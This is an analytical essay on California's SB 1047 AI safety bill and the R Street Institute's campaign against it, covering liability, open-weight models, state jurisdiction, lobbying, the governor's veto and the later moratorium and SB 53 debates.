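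Part of the trouble may be that the signers were using an argument about an older version of the bill. The members of Congress they quoted had also complained that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes", which closely matches the wording of a letter that Mozilla (2024) and two open-source AI organizations, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, sent Wiener on 8 August. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. By the time R Street signed its letter on 27 August, legislators had replaced this with reasonable care, which is a standard for the developer's conduct rather than a guarantee of an outcome.

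Some critics thought the bill was too lenient. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, argued that developers should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their models cause no matter how careful they were. He compared frontier models to blasting and hazardous waste disposal, which remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. His main concern was that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still cause a disaster. The Attorney General would struggle to prove carelessness if nobody had thought of a better precaution.

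Under strict liability, the company in the example might owe the full $600 million even if its testing had been excellent. Because some disasters would cost more than a developer could pay, Weil wanted mandatory insurance for models with potentially hazardous capabilities. He also wanted courts to be able to impose punitive damages, based on the size of the risk, after smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been likely. He thought it made little sense to base civil penalties on training costs, since an expensive model is not necessarily dangerous.

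Weil responded to the worry about innovation by arguing that a model should still be profitable to build if its value to society exceeds the harm it causes. This argument works better for a company that sells access to its model, since it can charge customers enough to cover the risk. A company that gives its model away collects little of the benefit but would still have to pay for the harm.

### Would the bill have phased out open models?

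Companies give models away by publishing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. People in the 2024 debate usually called such models "open source", although "open-weight" is more precise because many of them come with restrictive licenses or without their training data.

The June letter's signers accepted that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open model, but they predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They blamed the combination of precaution and liability without explaining much further. Other critics' arguments help to fill in the steps:

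1. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it cannot shut down other people's copies or monitor how they use them.
2. The bill would nevertheless make the developer shut down dangerous copies, report incidents and answer for modified versions.
3. The safest choice would be to keep the weights private.
4. As training runs grew, more models would cross the bill's threshold, so more of them would stay private.

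The second step was the weakest. Even the 5 June text required a developer to shut down only copies in its "custody, control, or possession". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the 18 June amendments was less clear, because it limited shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for the covered model itself. The committee's staff nonetheless assured open-source users that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", and the final text applied the limit to both. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, law professor Mark Lemley still objected that open-source companies could not ensure that an off switch worked, but the bill would not have required them to do so for copies outside their control.

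The bill's incident-reporting requirement raised a similar problem. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it would force developers to monitor every downstream use of an open model. By June, the bill required developers to report incidents involving derivative models only if they controlled those models, and the 72-hour deadline started when they learned of the incident.

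Liability for modified versions was a more serious concern. Mowshowitz supported the bill but thought its original definition of a derivative was too broad, because the first developer remained responsible no matter how much training someone else added. He suggested making the new developer responsible once the extra training reached 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. The 5 June text adopted the 25 percent figure, and legislators later replaced it with a fixed number of operations and a cost threshold.

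These changes would have protected a developer from liability for an extensively retrained version of its model, but they would have given less protection for cheap modifications like the one in the power grid example, which more criminals can afford. The developer would still have had to consider before release whether such modifications could make its model dangerous. After publishing the weights, it could not correct a mistake by adding safeguards or banning a user, as a developer that keeps its weights private can. The final bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so an open model's license could not have made the people who downloaded it liable.

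SB 1047 would therefore have made releasing weights riskier for the largest developers. Whether it would have phased out open models near the frontier would have depended on how dangerous those models were. A developer could still release a model if careful testing, including tests of modified versions, found no unreasonable risk of a critical harm. If testing found such a risk, the bill would have prevented the release, which Weil considered a reasonable restriction on open-source developers. The June letter's signers did not reply to any of this directly, but they pointed out that open models had been essential for research on AI safety and on how models work internally. Researchers could have kept using existing open models and new ones below the threshold, but these might not have had the abilities that most needed study.

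Developers might also have kept safe models private because they could not predict what a court would consider reasonable after a disaster. This is the strongest part of the open-source objection, but nobody knows how many releases this legal uncertainty would have affected.

Mozilla and the other two organizations shared many of these concerns but asked Wiener to change the bill rather than withdraw it. They said it would be unfair to make the developer of a word processor promise that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. This comparison shows why an absolute guarantee would be unreasonable. But a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, while SB 1047 covered only harms that a model had caused or materially enabled.

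The August amendments met some of the three organizations' requests. Legislators replaced the phrase "reasonable assurance", which the organizations had found too vague, and dropped a definition of open-source AI that the organizations considered too narrow. The bill still required developers to test for risks from derivative models, and it still allowed a state agency to change the computing threshold. Neither the August letter that R Street signed nor Thierer's essay after the veto mentioned open-source AI.

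### R Street's own writing on open source

R Street published two pieces on open-source AI in March 2024, about six weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047, but neither names the bill. The first, Thierer (2024), responded to the "Openness in AI Request for Comment" from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was considering whether to recommend limits on publishing model weights. R Street's *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution* made much the same case to a wider audience and warned against export controls and licensing.

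Thierer told the NTIA that government should favor neither open nor closed models. He also argued that American restrictions would not stop other countries from releasing open models. He pointed to Falcon 180B, which a government-supported institute in the United Arab Emirates released less than two months after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Falcon 180B was about 2.5 times the size of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a purely American rule could not keep open models out of criminals' hands, although a larger model is not always more capable.

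Thierer also noted that instructions for building weapons had long appeared in books and online videos. This is a weak objection to SB 1047, which had an exclusion for publicly available information. He wanted policy to focus on "bad outputs and bad actors", but he acknowledged research showing that it is hard to constrain how people use open models after release. That is a serious problem for his approach, because if misuse is hard to stop after release, the developer's decision to publish the weights may be the last good opportunity to prevent it.

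R Street's 2025 study *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes SB 1047 as requiring developers to certify that their models "posed no potential harm". That is wrong for every version discussed here. The June text expressly did not require certainty, and the final text prohibited unreasonable risks, which is far less demanding than prohibiting all potential harm.

The study is more candid about the drawbacks of open models than R Street's earlier pieces. It acknowledges that often no single organization is responsible for an open model's security, which can slow the response to misuse. It recommends that Congress consider "risk-tiered liability shields", which would broadly protect developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, from lawsuits over other people's misuse.

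A liability shield would give small developers more certainty. SB 1047 already exempted them from its main requirements, but a shield would also protect them from ordinary negligence claims, which would weaken the tort system that Thierer had recommended as an alternative to the bill. Unless Congress extended the shield to closed models, it would also favor open ones, contrary to the neutrality he had urged on the NTIA. For higher-risk uses, such as open-weight models that help manage a power grid, the study suggests extra testing under voluntary guidelines, but it does not say what a developer should owe if a criminal uses its model to attack a grid.

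## State rules with national reach, and the campaign for a veto

R Street objected to a single state writing the rules, though it would probably have opposed SB 1047 as a federal law too. The bill would have applied to any company that trained a covered model and did business in California, wherever it had its offices. In the essay R Street published after the veto, Thierer warned that this left California "free to regulate any AI company in America". He expected a "confusing compliance nightmare" if other states followed.

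The bill's thresholds would have covered only the handful of companies that build frontier models, so "any AI company" is an exaggeration. But a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a test that California requires before release becomes a test for the whole country. Reason, in the article that cited Thierer, called this the "Sacramento Effect" and gave California's 2018 privacy law as an earlier case, since many companies find it easier to follow the state's strict rules than to manage different standards. Kohler and Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, likewise noted in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that the state's laws on carbon emissions and privacy have long shaped national policy.

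This objection is as much democratic as economic, because legislators elected only by Californians would decide how much people in other states pay for caution. But those people could also be harmed if California required nothing. A model that a San Francisco company had not tested properly could help someone attack a power grid in Texas, and Texans would have had no vote on California's decision not to regulate.

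Reason also raised the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected one against a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

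Thierer's warning about conflicting rules is harder to assess, because his essay gives no example of two state rules that a developer could not obey at once. Suppose ten states had copied SB 1047 word for word. A developer could have used the same safety protocol and tests in all ten. It would still have had to file ten annual statements of compliance, and ten attorneys general might have sued over a single failure. If each had won the maximum penalty for a first violation, which was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, the penalties would have added up to the full cost.

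States that wrote their own versions would have added different definitions and deadlines, and developers would in practice have had to meet the strictest of each. Something like this has happened with privacy law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes conflicting state consent standards and businesses' complaints about the burden of California's law.

In June, Thierer and his co-signers had written that California would be an "unfortunate outlier" in American AI policy. That is nearly the opposite of fearing a patchwork, since a lone outlier doesn't create one, though both fears could have come true in turn.

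### Congress had not acted

Opponents of the bill wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI urged Newsom to leave the issue to Washington to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Members of Congress who asked for a veto cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies", according to a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024).

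That work had not produced a law requiring anyone to test a frontier model. Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions, and he blamed Congress for its "continuing paralysis" on technology. In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, Williams and Winters (2025) noted that their organizations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, had been asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law for more than 25 years. They see state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from later. Reason's article also conceded that states can move faster than Congress.

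Supporters of state regulation also doubt that a patchwork of state rules is so hard to comply with. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) points out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all deal with local rules. These examples are weaker than they look, because federal agencies set the main safety standards for cars and drugs, and states mostly regulate what those standards leave open. They show that companies can manage state rules on top of a federal system, an arrangement closer to what Thierer wanted than to what existed for AI in 2024.

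The jurisdiction argument is therefore more convincing if Congress was about to pass a similar law, because California could then reasonably have waited. Otherwise, leaving the matter to Congress meant leaving frontier models without specific rules.

### The campaigns for and against the bill

R Street was a small participant in a large campaign. Ten people, most of them from free-market or technology policy groups, signed the June letter, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also published. Thierer's co-signers were Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, Kristian Stout of ICLE, Lisa Nelson of ALEC Action, Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Nathan Leamer of the Digital First Project, and Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the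 White House budget office.

The August letter had more business backing. The R Street Institute signed it with the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. R Street was the only organization represented on both letters. Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, listed R Street under "additional organizations", well below the trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz.

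The better-known opponents included OpenAI, Meta, Google and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* names the eight House Democrats from California who wrote to Newsom on 15 August: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were still at an early stage and that the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as deepfakes. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Lofgren also lobbied lawmakers personally.

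Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred Hollywood figures. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, Anthropic came round to SB 1047 after legislators responded to the company's feedback. In a survey with neutral wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25.

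### R Street's funding and lobbying

Public records do not show that the companies opposing SB 1047 paid for R Street's work on it, but they also do not identify the sources of most of the institute's income. R Street's *About R Street* describes the institute as a nonprofit that takes no government money and links to its tax filings, but does not list its donors. ProPublica's *R Street Institute*, which compiles data from those filings, puts its 2024 revenue at $15.1 million, 99.2 percent of it from contributions.

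Grantable's *R Street Institute*, which draws on grantmakers' filings, lists $28.3 million in grants to R Street from 58 funders since 2018. The Hewlett Foundation gave the most, $7.1 million, and the Charles Koch Institute gave $935,000. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* records one award of $1.25 million for general operating support in March 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Legislature. Grants from technology trade groups were much smaller; the Consumer Technology Association gave $18,743 that year.

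R Street received about $83 million in contributions from 2018 to 2024, and the grants in Grantable's data account for only about a third of that. The data would not include direct gifts from companies and individuals. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organizations, connects Google to R Street, but such a link could mean many things, so it is not evidence that Google paid for work on SB 1047.

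Technology companies' support for some of R Street's allies is better documented. ITIF, the think tank where June signer Daniel Castro is a vice president, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among its current supporters. InfluenceWatch reports that Google lists TechFreedom among the groups that receive its most substantial policy contributions. These links don't establish who funded R Street, and Anthropic's presence on ITIF's list shows that donors and grantees can disagree.

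CalMatters' *R Street Institute*, a profile built from government data, lists the institute's position on SB 1047 as "Against", but the only appearances it lists by an R Street lobbyist are from 2017, on an unrelated bill. None of the records or reporting described here shows R Street paying a lobbyist to work on SB 1047 or meeting Newsom about it. Informal contact is possible, since the R Street Institute (2024) says in its annual impact report that its state staff, some of them in California, educate lawmakers and organize coalitions.

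Large companies spent far more in Sacramento, but not all of it concerned SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying from July through September, mostly against proposals to make technology platforms pay news publishers. Its filing covered more than 30 bills without breaking down the spending by bill. Wiener said that Google's effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" at the Capitol and took place more on social media.

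### Newsom's veto message and R Street's case

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom shared R Street's interest in evidence and in how people use AI, but he disagreed with it about how much the state should regulate AI.

| Question | Newsom | R Street |
|---|---|---|
| Should rules depend on use? | Yes; the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting | Yes; regulators should judge applications and outputs |
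| What should justify a rule? | Empirical evidence, including analysis of where AI capabilities are heading | Science, cost-benefit analysis and "provable risks" |
| Are smaller models a concern? | Yes; specialized ones may prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so | It called the size threshold arbitrary but did not ask for wider coverage |
| Should the state act before a catastrophe? | Yes; developers must adopt safety protocols | The August letter called the harms "entirely theoretical" |
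| May California act alone? | Possibly, especially if Congress does not act | It hoped other states would not copy the bill and expected federal agencies to lead |

The agreement on evidence is weaker than it appears, because an analysis of where AI is heading can justify a rule about dangers that have not yet appeared. Newsom also wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", which describes the August letter's signers fairly well.

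Thierer's essay gives readers little sense of these differences. He quoted four passages from the message and presented all of them as support for restraint:

- He wrote that Newsom rejected the bill because of the "potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Those words end a sentence that begins with the warning about smaller models, which he left out.
- He quoted Newsom's praise for expert work "rooted in science and fact" as a statement of what AI policy must be. Newsom was describing work already underway, although he did say elsewhere that a California law must rest on evidence.
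- He used the line that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself" to recommend humility and forbearance. In the same paragraph, Newsom said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.
- He quoted Newsom's wish to protect against "actual threats" without thwarting the technology's promise. Newsom had just promised to work on "legislation and regulation".

Thierer left out Newsom's refusal to wait for a catastrophe, his call for safety protocols and his acceptance that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The last omission matters most here because Thierer's essay objected to the bill's reach beyond California, which was not one of Newsom's grounds for vetoing it.

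### Did R Street influence the veto?

R Street and its allies may have had some influence on Newsom's veto, since they asked for it a month before he issued it and his reasons partly matched theirs. In *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, Greenhut quoted Thierer on regulating outputs and then wrote that the governor "seemed to recognize these points". He did not claim that R Street had persuaded Newsom, and he argued that the veto "isn't so much a political story about lobbying and special interests".

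Many people with more access had made the same points. The House Democrats wrote to Newsom 12 days before R Street and its allies, who quoted them in their own August letter. OpenAI made the patchwork argument directly to the governor. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) suggests he may not have needed much persuading. The labor leader Lorena Gonzalez told the newspaper that "his favorite word is 'innovation.'"

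Supporters of the bill blamed the veto on rich and well-connected opponents. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Both Transformer and Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor. Astral Codex Ten reported that he had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. These accounts come from the losing side, which had reason to blame donors rather than its own arguments. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw industry lobbying and opposition from members of Congress as key factors in the veto. Neither Roll Call's account nor Astral Codex Ten's mentions R Street.

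Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, doubted that the veto message was sincere. In a line-by-line reply on his blog, thezvi, he argued that a bill covering smaller models would have been even more likely to fail, so covering too little could not have been Newsom's real reason for vetoing this one. He suggested that worry about innovation, successful lobbying and presidential ambition were likelier motives. If he is right, the similarities between the message and R Street's case are weak evidence of who persuaded Newsom, because he could have taken a respectable explanation from anyone.

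In its 2024 impact report, R Street did not claim to have helped defeat SB 1047 either. The report lists Thierer's spring analysis of state AI bills ninth among 25 publications. In its next annual report, however, the R Street Institute (2025) took credit for "originating the idea of an AI moratorium".

R Street probably helped supply and repeat arguments that made a veto easier to defend. There is no good evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without R Street's involvement. A record of a meeting, or a memo from the governor's staff citing Thierer, would change that assessment.

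### From the veto to a moratorium on state laws

After the veto, R Street praised a model state law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, whose sister organization, ALEC Action, had been represented on the June letter. In April 2025 Thierer went further, proposing to a House working group that Congress stop most state AI regulation through a "learning period moratorium". Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, based part of his case on the early internet, which had grown without what he called "50 different state Computer Control Commissions".

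Thierer made a similar argument in May in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, where he counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". He added that the moratorium would still have let states pass technology-neutral laws. The House approved a ten-year version that month as part of a large budget bill.

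Senators then cut the moratorium to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money before voting 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Opposition came from both parties, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes objections from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

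The proposal also strengthened the reply about congressional inaction. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could say that federal rules were coming, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* accused Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier of offering a false choice between coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws, when the real alternative was almost no lasting federal law.

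Before Thierer testified at a House hearing in September 2025, the Consumer Federation of America challenged him by name. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database to check the claim that big Democratic states were filling the country with AI laws. Of 1,065 state AI bills active that year, only 219 had become law, and 136 of those came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. A narrower tracker listed 56 bills that would regulate private companies generally, and six of them had passed.

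These figures are a good answer to Thierer's count of 1,000 bills, since most of those bills would never bind anyone. They are a weaker answer to his point about California, because one strict law in a state where every large developer does business can matter more than a hundred minor ones elsewhere.

California passed such a law, though a milder one than SB 1047. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded support from Anthropic and opposition from two of the August letter's signers, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

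Newsom signed SB 53, although it still targeted large models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and California was again acting without Congress. R Street had objected to both features. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, which suggests that Newsom had objected more to the heavy obligations than to regulating models. He may also have changed his mind after reading his expert group's report.

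Thierer kept arguing for federal preemption after the moratorium failed. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, he and Frazier called a national standard that overrides state rules "essential". He was still making the case in March 2026 on the DC EKG podcast episode *State AI Laws, Preemption and Health Innovation with Adam Thierer*, where he discussed states trying to set national standards from Albany or Sacramento. By then his examples included mental health chatbots, and he had predicted a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot rules that courts would take years to sort out.
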